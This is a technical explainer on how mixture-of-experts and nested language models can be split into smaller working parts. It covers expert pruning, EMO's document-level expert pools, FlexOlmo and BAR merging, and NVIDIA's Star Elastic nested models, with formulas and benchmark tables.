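An MoE model may survive losing half its experts because it has spare capacity or because the deleted experts specialise in something else. Spare capacity can't be the whole explanation, because it matters which experts are deleted. Deleting a random half of GPT-OSS's experts cut the translation score to 0.377, while keeping the half with the highest routing mass left it at 0.864. When Martin and colleagues deleted the experts with the highest routing mass, the model did even worse than under random deletion. Lasby and colleagues' calibration tests also point to specialisation,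 since experts chosen with web text preserved different abilities from those chosen with code.

The specialisation is fairly broad. Martin and colleagues removed three-quarters of the experts and compared the sets that remained for different languages. For an average pair of languages, 74% of the experts in either set were in both, against 16% for random sets of the same size. Many of the remaining experts therefore seem to serve functions shared across languages, including following instructions and formatting answers as well as translating. The results also suggest some spare capacity, because removing the other experts did little harm to performance in languages that were not used to select which experts to keep.

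Whole experts are convenient to remove, but a skill probably isn't confined to particular experts. Zhou and colleagues found that the neurons for one domain were scattered across experts that also serve other domains. They then pruned neurons across all experts instead of deleting whole experts. When they kept 75% of the neurons in GLM-4.7-Flash, this method scored an average of 2.9 points higher than REAP over eleven tasks.

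Martin and colleagues tested only translation, so it is unknown whether their specialists lost other abilities. The experts they kept, together with the intact attention layers, are sufficient for translation. They retrained only the models pruned by routing mass. In Llama-3.2-1B, retraining eliminated the advantage of carefully chosen neurons over random ones. Training a randomly pruned GPT-OSS on the same 10,000 examples would show whether the choice of experts still matters after retraining.

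## EMO: training expert groups to work alone

Pruning starts with a finished model, so its success depends on how ordinary training happened to arrange the experts. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) changed the training instead. Their model, also named EMO, comes from the University of California, Berkeley, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. They wanted users to be able to take out the experts for one subject and run them alone, while the full model remained a good general model.

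An ordinary MoE makes this difficult because its router chooses experts separately for each token. One expert may handle prepositions and another punctuation, and every text contains both, so even a task on a single subject can use most of the experts.

### One pool of experts per document

Tokens in the same document usually belong to the same subject. During training, EMO therefore makes all the tokens in a document choose their experts from one limited pool, though different documents can have different pools. Nobody has to label the documents by subject, because the router's own preferences determine the pool. For each token *t*, the router gives every expert *e* a probability *p*. EMO averages these probabilities over the document's *T* tokens, and the *d* experts with the highest averages form the pool *D*:

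$$D = \operatorname{Top}_d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_e(t)\right), \qquad \hat{p}_e(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_e(t)}{\sum_{j \in D} p_j(t)} & \text{if } e \in D \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second formula sets the probability of every expert outside the pool to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one. Each token then goes to the few experts with the highest rescaled probabilities. A shared expert also runs on every token, whichever experts are in the pool.

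Ai2's announcement of the model, *EMO* (2026), illustrates the method with ten experts, two of which run for each token, and a pool of four. The invented probabilities below extend that example to two documents. For simplicity, "the" has the same probabilities in both.

| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical article, average | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
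| Film review, average | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| The word "the" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The medical article gets experts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the film review gets 4, 6, 7 and 9. An ordinary router would send "the" to experts 5 and 1 in both documents, but expert 5 is in neither pool. In the medical article, the probabilities of the four available experts add up to 0.40, so "the" goes to experts 1 and 4 with weights of 0.50 and 0.25. In the film review, the probabilities of the four available experts add up to 0.30, so "the" goes to experts 7 and 4 with weights of 0.50 and 0.33.

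Training then adjusts experts 1 and 4 to handle "the" in medical text, and experts 7 and 4 to handle it in film reviews. An expert that specialised in the word "the" would be of little use, because it would be outside most documents' pools. Each pool has to cover everything its documents need, including grammar, so several groups probably learn some of the same general skills, like Pan and Rajan's overlapping digit modules. However, the shared expert and the attention layers can hold part of what all subjects need.

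### Pool size and load balancing

A small pool produces groups of experts that work closely together, but it leaves the router few experts to choose from for each token. If the pool is no larger than the number of experts that run per token, every token in the document uses the same ones. If it contains all the experts, the model is an ordinary MoE.

Wang and colleagues first fixed the pool at 32 of 128 experts, and then tried drawing its size at random for each document. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, for models trained on 130 billion tokens:

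| Pool size during training | 8 experts kept | 16 kept | 32 kept | 64 kept | All 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 | 29.6 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 35.6 | 33.6 |
| Random, from 8 to 128 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 38.1 |

The model with the fixed pool did best with 32 experts and got worse when it could use the full set. Random pool sizes gave better results at every size, including 32, so the final model uses random sizes.

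The pools also conflicted with load balancing, a standard part of MoE training. Without it, a router tends to send nearly everything to a few experts, and the others never learn. Developers therefore add a penalty for uneven use:

$$L_{LB} = n \sum_{e=1}^{n} f_e\,P_e$$

Here *n* is the number of experts, *f* is the share of token assignments that go to expert *e*, and *P* is the average probability the router gives to that expert. If ten experts are used equally, the penalty is 10 × 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If the router spreads a medical article's tokens evenly over its pool of four experts and sends none to the other six, the penalty is 10 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 2.5. To lower the penalty, the router would have to spread the article's tokens over more experts, but it can only use the four in the pool.

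Many training systems compute this penalty over only a few documents at a time, but when Wang and colleagues did so, training became unstable. They fixed this by counting expert use across the documents on all their processors, a method Alibaba also used to train its Qwen3 models. Over many documents, the pools can cover all the experts, so the penalty can fall to 1 even though each document uses only its own pool.

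### What a quarter of the experts can do

EMO has 14 billion weights, about 1 billion of them active for each token. It has 128 experts, including the shared one, and eight run per token. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on a final 50 billion while gradually lowering the learning rate. As a baseline, they trained an ordinary MoE with the same architecture on the same data. This baseline is strong, since it beats the earlier open model OLMoE on four of five sets of tests after a fifth as much training.

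| Full model | Nine multiple-choice tests | Five tests of written answers | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MoE | 63.9 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
| EMO | 63.1 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. EMO trails on four of the five measures, by 0.8 to 1.9 points, though Wang and colleagues describe the two models as matched. A second pair of models, trained on 130 billion tokens, showed the same pattern, with EMO slightly ahead on MMLU and slightly behind on the other four. Modularity therefore probably lowers scores slightly.

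Wang and colleagues made a sub-model for a subject such as physics or law by running sample questions through the model and keeping only the experts in each layer with the highest average routing probability. With 25% of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 point on average and the ordinary MoE lost about 10. With 12.5% left, they lost about 3 and 15 points respectively.

These models are small, so their scores were not high to begin with. EMO's accuracy on MMLU fell from 42.8% to 41.4% with 32 experts and to 39.9% with 16. Guessing gives 25%, so the 16-expert subsets kept about 84% of the full model's margin over chance. Ai2 notes that the smallest subsets of the ordinary MoE often did no better than guessing. They also lost the ability to write. In one problem, Harry slept nine hours and James slept two-thirds as long, and the models had to work out how much longer Harry slept. With eight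 experts, EMO reached the correct answer, three hours, while the ordinary model printed "2005" over and over.

The difference between the two models persisted after Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the subsets on their subjects. But they made only one pass through the training questions, often a few hundred of them. Longer training might narrow the gap, as it did between well-chosen and random neurons in Llama-3.2-1B.

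A user whose hardware has little memory could also train a small model from scratch. Among models trained on 130 billion tokens, EMO's 32-expert subsets matched or beat an MoE built with only 32 experts. Its 8-expert subsets matched or beat a dense model of the same size and scored nearly twice as high on GSM8K. However, each small model had to cover every subject, while EMO supplied a different subset for each. EMO's subsets did worse than the small models on the "other" category of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which collects questions that fit no single subject. Wang and colleagues leave this category out of their averages because it is not a specific domain.

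Choosing the experts takes very little data. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a subset chosen with a single prompt containing five worked questions performed about as well as one chosen with the full set of sample questions. Without worked questions in the prompts, five examples were enough to keep the loss modest. When experts were chosen at random, EMO's accuracy soon fell to chance as the subsets shrank.

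### Topics instead of prepositions

To see what the experts had specialised in, Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and grouped them into 32 clusters by how the router weighted the experts for each token. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, labelled the clusters. In the ordinary MoE the labels included prepositions, proper names and definite articles. In EMO they included health and medicine, news reporting, US politics, and film and music. In an example from Ai2, almost all the tokens in a health article would fall in EMO's health cluster, while in the ordinary MoE the largest share would fall in the cluster for possessives and definite articles.

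The training rule requires tokens from one document to share experts, so their clustering is expected. A second test shows that subjects also differ in the experts they use, even though the rule does not require two health articles, for example, to have similar pools. Wang and colleagues compared expert use across 20 million web pages, which an existing dataset sorts into 24 subjects. On a scale where 1 means identical use, most pairs of subjects scored above 0.6 in the ordinary MoE and below 0.4 in EMO. The division was clearest in the later layers, and the early layers of both models showed little of it.

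Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off the expert groups for gambling or adult content in a children's product, or restrict access to biomedical knowledge. Their experiments do not test this. The experiments show that a group of experts is sufficient for its subject, but not that the full model needs that group to handle the subject.

### Why some ordinary models survive pruning

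Wang and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn modularity during training and that no method of choosing experts can recover it afterwards. But Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from two very large ordinary models with almost no loss on code, and Martin and colleagues did much the same for translation with GPT-OSS-20B.

Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, provide the closest comparison, because they also kept as little as a quarter of the experts. They pruned DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, ordinary MoE models with 671 billion weights and 256 experts per layer. R1 reasons at length before it answers, and V3 does not. Their method, EASY-EP, scores an expert *e* by

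$$I_e = \sum_{t} r_e(t)\,\lVert F_e(t)\rVert\,s(t), \qquad s(t) = 1-\cos\big(h(t),\,h(t)+y(t)\big)$$

As in REAP, *r* is the router weight and *F* the expert's output. The extra factor *s* compares the residual stream *h* before and after the layer adds the experts' combined output *y*, and gives more weight to tokens for which the direction of the stream changes a lot. Unlike REAP, EASY-EP adds up the scores instead of averaging them, so frequent use counts in an expert's favour. For each subject, Dong and colleagues calibrated on 25 questions together with the model's own answers. Each cell gives the score of the full model, then with half the experts, then with a quarter:

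| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.1 / 79.2 / 72.8 | 55.7 / 55.2 / 53.1 |
| Programming | 63.3 / 61.1 / 42.5 | 48.5 / 46.7 / 28.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 70.9 / 70.1 / 67.5 | 66.9 / 65.3 / 57.4 |
| Medical exams | 92.7 / 91.7 / 26.6 | 87.5 / 86.7 / 84.6 |
| Finance exams | 82.1 / 78.8 / 33.9 | 64.2 / 63.6 / 72.5 |
| Average of eight tests | 67.2 / 66.6 / 45.2 | 54.1 / 54.1 / 49.2 |

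The share of experts removed explains much of the conflict. Most of the successful pruning of ordinary models removed half the experts, while EMO's advantage is clearest when three-quarters or more are removed. With three-quarters removed, R1 lost a third of its average score, and GPT-OSS collapsed at around the same level. But V3 kept 91% of its average score with a quarter of its experts, so pruning this heavily does not always break an ordinary MoE.

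The selection method also matters, but it doesn't explain everything. With a quarter of R1's experts left, EASY-EP averaged 45.2, compared with 8.8 for ranking by total router weight and 3.3 for random choice. Wang and colleagues tried EASY-EP on their own ordinary MoE. It did better than ranking by routing probability when they kept many experts, but scores still fell sharply as the subsets shrank. EMO did about equally well with either method.

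Size may be a larger part of the answer. A quarter of DeepSeek-V3 still has more than 160 billion weights, over ten times as many as the whole of EMO, which leaves more room for spare capacity. DeepSeek-V3's experts may also specialise more by subject. When Dong and colleagues deleted the experts that ranked in R1's top half for mathematics but not for code or science, R1's score in competition mathematics fell by 9.75 points, while its science score fell by only 1.72 and its programming score rose by 1.95. The finding that ordinary experts specialise in things like prepositions may therefore not apply to much larger models.

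The results also depend on the task, in ways that are hard to explain. With a quarter of its experts, R1 still solved most of the competition problems but failed the medical exams, which V3 passed easily at the same level of pruning. Dong and colleagues suspect that pruning damages a reasoning model's ability to write at length, but competition mathematics also requires long reasoning, and R1 kept nearly all of its skill at it. The test format also doesn't explain why Wang and colleagues' ordinary MoE failed, because their tests were mostly multiple choice, which usually makes pruned models look better than they are.

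A model can also keep working after losing some experts even if its skills don't divide cleanly between groups of experts. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested whether removing a group of experts harms only the skill it seems to serve. They used Command A+, an ordinary MoE from Cohere with 218 billion weights and 128 experts. Before removing any experts, they picked six groups of 16, one each for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning, based on which experts the router favoured for each skill. A group counted as a module if removing it hurt its own skill more than removing random experts did, and hurt every other skill at most a third as much.

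Only the Arabic group passed their stricter statistical rule. Removing it raised the model's loss on Arabic text by 1.80, so the model gave the correct next token about a sixth of its former probability on average. The loss on English, the next worst affected language, rose by 0.43. Removing the Spanish group raised the loss on Spanish by 1.29 and on Arabic by 0.43, right at the rule's limit. Results for the other groups depended on the test. Without the code group, the model became much worse at predicting the text of programming problems but solved as many of 60 exercises as before. The mathematics group looked separate when Salomone and colleagues measured the probability of correct solutions, but removing it also damaged general reasoning in a small test of actual answers.

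They also found that ordinary models differ. In Qwen3-30B, the overlap between the most-used experts was 0.60 for two languages and 0.19 for a language and a task, where 1 means the same experts. In Command A+, it was 0.49 for two languages and 0.40 for a language and a skill. The comparisons are not identical, but they point to a real difference that nobody has explained. No study here varied model size while keeping training and tests the same, and Wang and colleagues trained EMO at only one size, so it is unclear how much the pool rule would add to a model as large as DeepSeek-V3.

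### Domains fixed in advance

Earlier projects gave each expert a subject by sorting the training data beforehand. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, made three copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B and trained them separately on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They then combined the copies and the original into one MoE, using each model's feed-forward blocks as experts and averaging the four models' attention weights. They trained the MoE on all the data for another 80 billion tokens. Its average score was 47.9, compared with 40.7 for the original Llama and 44.5 for a single dense model trained on the same data.

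The final training partly erased the division by subject. The router sent many tokens in school mathematics problems to the code expert and the original Llama expert, although it used the mathematics expert more for harder problems. Without load balancing, the router hardly used the code expert.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by never training the experts together. The method is for organisations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data. Each organisation receives the same public model and adds one expert beside the existing feed-forward block in each layer. It trains only that expert and the router's weights for it, and freezes everything else. The experts work together afterwards because each has learned to work alongside the same frozen model. In a version with four experts, training without the frozen model alongside cut the average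 score from 46.7 to 38.8.

The full FlexOlmo combines the public model with seven experts on subjects such as news, code and mathematics. It averaged 52.4, against 42.4 for the public model. The four-expert version scored 47.8 after a little extra router training on public data. An ordinary MoE trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

Removing the news expert from FlexOlmo made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on other tasks. Removing that expert also deletes everything the model learned from the closed news collection, because no other weights were trained on it. Removing a group of experts from EMO might not delete everything it learned from news articles, since they may have shaped many of its experts. But users can split FlexOlmo only into parts that its developers chose before training. With EMO, someone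 with a few chemistry questions can extract a group of experts for chemistry even though nobody planned one.

### Returning a part to the whole, and starting late

If a sub-model stays compatible with its parent, its owner can improve it and put it back. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-expert subset of EMO and used it to replace the corresponding experts in the full model. The merged model did better than the original full model but worse than the fine-tuned subset alone. It may have fallen short of the subset because the router could again send tokens to the other 96 experts, which had not been fine-tuned. Wang and colleagues call the test preliminary and give no scores, so it is unclear how large the gain was or whether performance on other subjects fell.

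Ai2's *Train separately, merge together* gives stronger evidence from BAR, a successor to FlexOlmo with experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Replacing the code expert with a better-trained one raised the combined model's code score by 16.5 points. Further training of the mathematics expert raised its mathematics score by 13 points. Scores in other subjects hardly changed in either case, and only that expert and the router needed new training.

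FlexOlmo's method of freezing all the shared layers failed when Ai2 used it to teach models new behaviour instead of new knowledge. During reinforcement learning, the model made no progress. A tool-use expert scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen and 46.4 when the layers that handle token input and output were trained too. BAR therefore trains some of the shared layers along with each expert, then averages the resulting versions of those layers. Across all the tests, BAR scored an average of 49.1, compared with 46.7 for Branch-Train-MiX and 50.5 for retraining the whole model, which takes far more compute.

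Wang and colleagues also tested whether a developer could make an existing MoE divisible. They trained an ordinary MoE on 1 trillion tokens and applied the pool rule only during the final 50 billion, less than 5% of the total. The table compares its MMLU accuracy with that of EMO, which followed the rule from the start:

| Pool rule applied | 8 experts kept | 16 kept | 32 kept | 64 kept | All 128 |
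|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 36.1 | 39.9 | 41.4 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Only in the final phase | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.8 | 41.3 | 42.3 |

With a quarter of its experts, the model that started EMO training late lost 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 for the model trained with EMO from the start. With an eighth, it lost 6.9 points, compared with 2.9. These losses were still much smaller than the ordinary MoE's, so a developer who already has a trained model may be able to get a good part of the benefit without training a new one from scratch.

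## Nested models: several sizes in one set of weights

A nested model contains a smaller model, which may contain an even smaller one. Every size handles every subject, whereas each group of experts in EMO serves only one. A company can store a single file of weights and run whichever size fits on a given phone or server. The company also doesn't have to train each size separately, as developers do for most model families.

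### MatFormer and Gemma 3n

Devvrit, Kudugunta and colleagues (2023), in *MatFormer*, nested the neurons in each MLP block. Their language models come in four sizes, which use the first eighth, quarter or half of the neurons in every block, or all of them. A size with *m* neurons per block computes

$$F_m(x) = \sigma\big(x\,W_{in}[1{:}m]^{\top}\big)\,W_{out}[1{:}m]$$

where *W*[1:*m*] stands for the first *m* rows of a weight matrix and σ is the non-linear function. Each training step picks one size at random and updates only the weights in it. The first eighth of the neurons therefore train at every step, while the last half train only when the largest size comes up.

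In a family whose largest model has 850 million weights, all four sizes predicted text better than four separate models given the same total amount of training. Users can also vary the width from layer to layer. This procedure, called Mix'n'Match, yields hundreds of model sizes that were not trained directly, and these models did about as well as their size would suggest.

Google used the design in Gemma 3n, a model for phones and laptops. As Sanseviero and Ballantyne explain in *Introducing Gemma 3n* (2025), the larger version, E4B, contains the smaller E2B, which runs up to twice as fast. Developers can also extract models of intermediate size by narrowing the MLP blocks from 16,384 neurons to as few as 8,192 and by skipping some layers. According to Google's *Gemma 3n model overview*, the smaller model can run without activating the rest of the larger one. At launch, a running model could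 not yet switch between sizes by itself.

Gemma 4 again includes an E2B and an E4B, but the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate training set-up for each and doesn't mention nesting, so Google seems to have gone back to training the two separately. Other groups have continued to work on nesting. In *Matryoshka Language Model Suites*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained a family in which one pass through the largest model also produces the outputs of all the smaller ones.

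### Cutting out a smaller model as a slice

The chipmaker NVIDIA starts from a finished model instead. Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron Elastic*, turned a reasoning model with 12 billion weights into one that also contains models with 9 and 6 billion. Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Star Elastic*, extended the method to Nemotron Nano v3, an MoE model with 30 billion weights. Besides attention and MoE layers, this model has Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with every earlier one.

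The method first ranks the parent's components. The researchers ran 1,024 text samples through the model and scored each neuron and each dimension of the residual stream by the size of its activations. They scored attention heads by the size of their output and experts by the REAP score. They scored each layer by removing it and measuring how much the model's predictions changed.

They then sorted the components so that the most important come first. Sorting does not change what the full model computes, as long as all the weights that belong to a component move together. Take an MLP block with four neurons that reads a residual stream with three dimensions. For simplicity, the calibration sample is a single token, for which the stream holds the values 3, 1 and 2. Each row of the matrix contains one neuron's incoming weights, and the result gives the four activations before the non-linear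 function:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\2&3&0\\0&2&1\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\9\\4\\5\end{pmatrix}$$

From most to least important, the neurons are 2, 4, 3 and 1, and the dimensions are 1, 3 and 2. Sorting the rows and columns in that order gives

$$\left(\begin{array}{cc|c}2&0&3\\1&1&0\\\hline 0&1&2\\1&-1&0\end{array}\right)\begin{pmatrix}3\\2\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}9\\5\\4\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

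The activations are the same as before, in a new order. The smaller model is the block in the top left corner, with two neurons and two dimensions:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6\\5\end{pmatrix}$$

The slice keeps four of the 12 weights. One activation is still correct, but the other is 6 instead of 9 because the slice lacks the least important dimension.

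In a real model, such errors add up over many layers. In a preliminary test, Taghibakhshi and colleagues cut 15% of the dimensions from the residual stream of Nemotron Nano v3. The pruned model scored 40.8% on AIME mathematics competition problems before any retraining, and 85.1%, close to the parent's level, after distillation on 15 billion tokens. Ranking and sorting therefore only provide a starting point, and the slice needs further training to perform well.

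The three final sizes differ only in two widths:

| | 30B | 23B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the residual stream | 2,688 | 2,304 | 1,920 |
| Neurons per expert | 1,856 | 1,600 | 960 |
| Weights active per token | 3.6 billion | 2.8 billion | 2.0 billion |

All three models have the same layers, the same attention heads and 128 experts in each MoE layer. The 12B model keeps every expert but only about 37% of each expert's weights. The method can also remove layers, but in an early trial, after a 15% cut and some distillation, a model with fewer layers kept 95.2% of the original's average score, while a narrower model kept 98.1%.

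### Choosing the widths and training every size together

A small network called a router chooses the widths. Its input is the target size, rather than the text as in an MoE layer's router, and its output is a probability for each candidate width. Early in training, the model runs a blend of the candidates. Suppose the router gives a probability of 0.7 to 1,600 neurons per expert and 0.3 to 960. The first 960 neurons run at full strength, the next 640 at 0.7 and the others not at all. The probabilities sharpen during training until the router selects one width for each size. After that, users can cut out the slices and run them without the router.

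The model and the router train together on the loss

$$L = D_{KL}\big(p_{parent}\,\|\,p_{size}\big) + \lambda\,\big|C-\hat{C}\big|$$

The first term measures how much the next-token probabilities of the current size differ from the parent's. In the second term, *C* is the number of active weights at the widths the router has chosen, and *Ĉ* is the target number. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original parent. The nested 30B model also learns from this copy, so it has a fixed standard while its weights adapt to the two smaller models.

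Star Elastic used about 160 billion tokens in two stages. The first stage used 100 billion tokens in sequences of 8,192, split equally among the three model sizes. The second used 60 billion tokens in longer sequences of 49,152, because reasoning models have to handle long chains of thought. In this stage, the 30B model got half of the samples, the 23B model 30% and the 12B model 20%. In the earlier Nemotron Elastic, the long-sequence stage raised the 6B model's score on AIME 2025 from 56.9% to 68.1%, and the 12B model's from 72.9% to 75.8%.

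### Why the largest size suffers

NVIDIA's researchers adopted the unequal shares because equal ones had hurt the largest model. Taghibakhshi and colleagues compared the two for the second stage of Nemotron Elastic. GPQA is a test of graduate-level science:

| Model | AIME 2025, equal shares | AIME 2025, unequal | GPQA, equal shares | GPQA, unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested 6B | 67.7 | 68.1 | 55.3 | 53.8 |
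| Nested 9B | 75.0 | 75.4 | 62.8 | 62.5 |
| Nested 12B | 72.3 | 75.8 | 61.1 | 63.3 |
| Original 12B | 72.5 | – | 65.3 | – |

Unequal shares helped the 12B model on both tests at little cost to the others, though it still trailed its parent on GPQA.

The small matrix above shows how sizes can conflict. The slice produces a 6 where the full model produces a 9. Training could correct this by raising the top-left weight from 2 to 3, since 3 × 3 = 9. But the full model uses the same weight, so its activation would rise from 9 to 12. If three sizes share the updates equally, two out of three updates train one of the smaller models.

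A second problem arises when a nested model trains from scratch. If each step trains one random size, the outermost weights miss most of the updates. Jin, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ShellElastic*, compared several ways of training a family of five sizes with 375 to 906 million weights. The table gives the loss on new text, where lower is better:

| Training method | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
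|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate models, a full run each | 3.007 | 2.926 | 2.870 |
| Five separate models sharing the steps of one run | 3.208 | 3.141 | 3.093 |
| MatFormer | 3.072 | 2.975 | 2.963 |
| ShellElastic | 3.055 | 2.967 | 2.925 |

The table shows how this result fits with MatFormer outperforming separate models. MatFormer does clearly better when the separate models have to share its training budget. When each gets a full run, which takes five times as many steps in total, MatFormer is worse by 0.065 at the smallest size and 0.093 at the largest.

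ShellElastic avoids the missed updates. Its residual stream has a core surrounded by shells, and each shell reads from the core and the inner shells but never from the outer ones. Adding a shell therefore leaves everything inside it unchanged, and a single pass through the full model can train all five sizes at every step. In a smaller family, going back to training one random size per step raised the largest model's loss by 0.095, while training almost only the largest size lowered its loss by just 0.013. So in this design, missed updates do far more harm than competition between sizes. NVIDIA's outer weights were already well trained at the start, so competition more likely explains why its full model declined.

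### Accuracy and savings

The table shows Star Elastic's results in percent, beside those of the original parent and Qwen3-30B. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and the last row averages three tests of customer service with tools:

| Test | Nested 12B | Nested 23B | Nested 30B | Parent | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 78.5 | 85.6 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 80.0 |
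| GPQA | 57.4 | 69.8 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 70.8 |
| Programming | 55.2 | 67.3 | 72.7 | 71.8 | 68.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 68.3 | 76.1 | 78.6 | 78.9 | 81.1 |
| IFBench | 64.0 | 67.4 | 70.6 | 70.8 | 43.3 |
| Customer service | 34.4 | 41.7 | 45.3 | 43.1 | 45.8 |

The nested 30B model is about as good as its parent. The 23B model scores 2 to 5 points lower than the nested 30B model, and the 12B model scores 7 to 17 points lower.

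NVIDIA says its nested models match or beat separately trained models of similar size, but it did not train separate 23B and 12B versions of this parent. Nemotron Elastic allows a closer comparison, because NVIDIA had also pruned and distilled a separate 9B model from the same parent. The nested 9B model averaged 75.95 on six reasoning tests, and the separate one averaged 75.99. The nested 12B model averaged 77.41, compared with 77.38 for the original parent.

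The abstract of "Star Elastic" claims that the method needs 360 times fewer training tokens than training from scratch and seven times fewer than the best earlier compression method. Both figures come from the older 12B parent, and some of the numbers behind them are estimates:

| Way to obtain a 6B and a 9B model | Trial runs | Final training | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training both from scratch | – | 40 trillion | 40 trillion |
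| Pruning and distilling each separately | 480 billion | 270 billion | 750 billion |
| Nemotron Elastic | – | 110 billion | 110 billion |

Most of Nemotron Elastic's sevenfold saving comes from skipping the trial runs that the earlier method uses to find a good shape for each model. Compared with the earlier method's final training alone, the saving is about 2.5-fold. The token counts for both methods exclude the parent model's training, as do those for the pruned Llama models.

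All three sizes of Star Elastic together take up 58.9 gigabytes, the same as the 30B model alone, while separate files would need 126.1. A user who wants only the 12B model can extract it and store 23.2 gigabytes. On one of NVIDIA's data-centre chips, the 12B model produces text 2.4 times as fast as the full model when each handles as many requests at once as fit in memory. NVIDIA also made a version of all three with mostly 4-bit weights, which shrinks the 12B model to 8 gigabytes. Rounding the weights lowered the 30B model's average accuracy by about 4%. A short further distillation, which again trained all three sizes, recovered part of the loss, and each size ended up with 97–99% of its score before rounding.

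### A small model to think and a large one to answer

A reasoning model spends most of its tokens on thinking. On GPQA, with thinking capped at 16,000 tokens, the nested 30B model wrote about 10,500 tokens of thinking and 1,000 tokens of answer per question. To save time, Taghibakhshi and colleagues use one size of the nested model for thinking and another for answering, instead of the usual method of stopping the thinking early.

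For most time limits, thinking with the 23B model and answering with the 30B model gave the best results. The reverse order was slightly more accurate at long time limits, and pairings of the 12B and 30B models were best at very short ones. Compared with the parent's usual method of limiting its thinking, switching sizes gave up to 16% higher accuracy and up to 1.9 times lower latency. NVIDIA's explanation is that a weaker model is good enough for long reasoning, but a stronger one is needed to turn that reasoning into a correct and well-formed answer. Thinking also makes up about nine-tenths of the text, so a faster model saves most of its time there. The timings depend partly on the set-up, because the smaller models processed more requests at once.

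Two unrelated models could also divide the work in this way, but with nesting the smaller model takes up no extra memory. Nesting may also let the larger model continue from the smaller one's cache, the stored results of processing the text so far. In a test with the older family, the 6B model processed school mathematics problems and the 12B model wrote the solutions from the 6B model's cache. The 12B model got 90.2% right, compared with 90.9% when it processed the problems itself. Common software can't yet pass a cache from one model to the other, so the measured times include processing the text again at each switch.

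Generation can also alternate between sizes every few tokens. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first it rejects. Devvrit and colleagues found that a nested pair with a shared cache generated text 14–16% faster than the large model alone, while a separately trained pair was 8–10% faster. The nested pair gains more partly because its two models agree more often, so the large model rejects fewer drafted tokens.

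### Putting the teacher's layers back

Users of Star Elastic can extract only the sizes that NVIDIA trained. *Boomerang Distillation Enables Zero-Shot Model Size Interpolation* (Kangaslahti, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) shows how to obtain many sizes after training only one small model. The method removes up to half of a teacher's layers to make a student, distils the teacher into that student, and then puts the teacher's layers back a few at a time.

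Suppose the teacher has six layers and the student starts with copies of layers 1, 3, 5 and 6. Training turns these into 1′, 3′, 5′ and 6′. Layer 1′ now has to do the work of the teacher's layers 1 and 2, and layer 3′ has to do the work of layers 3 and 4. Replacing 3′ with the original layers 3 and 4 gives a working model with five layers. Replacing 1′ with layers 1 and 2 as well gives one with six. Neither replacement needs further training.

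The swap can work only if a student layer leaves the residual stream in roughly the state that the corresponding teacher layers would have left it in. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore add an alignment term to the usual losses for predicting text and imitating the teacher:

$$L_{align} = \sum_i \left(1 - \frac{h^{S}_i \cdot h^{T}_{e(i)}}{\lVert h^{S}_i\rVert\,\lVert h^{T}_{e(i)}\rVert}\right)$$

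Here *h* with superscript *S* is the stream after student layer *i*, and *h* with superscript *T* is the stream after the last teacher layer that student layer *i* replaces. The term is zero when the two streams always point in the same direction.

In the main experiment, the teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student had 2.7 billion weights and trained on 2.1 billion tokens. As the teacher's layers returned, accuracy rose smoothly from the student's level to the teacher's. The method depends on several conditions:

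- The student has to start from the teacher's own layers. When it started from random weights and trained on the same loss, putting the teacher's layers back brought almost no improvement.
- The student has to train after the cut. Removing the same layers without any training caused a sharp drop in accuracy.
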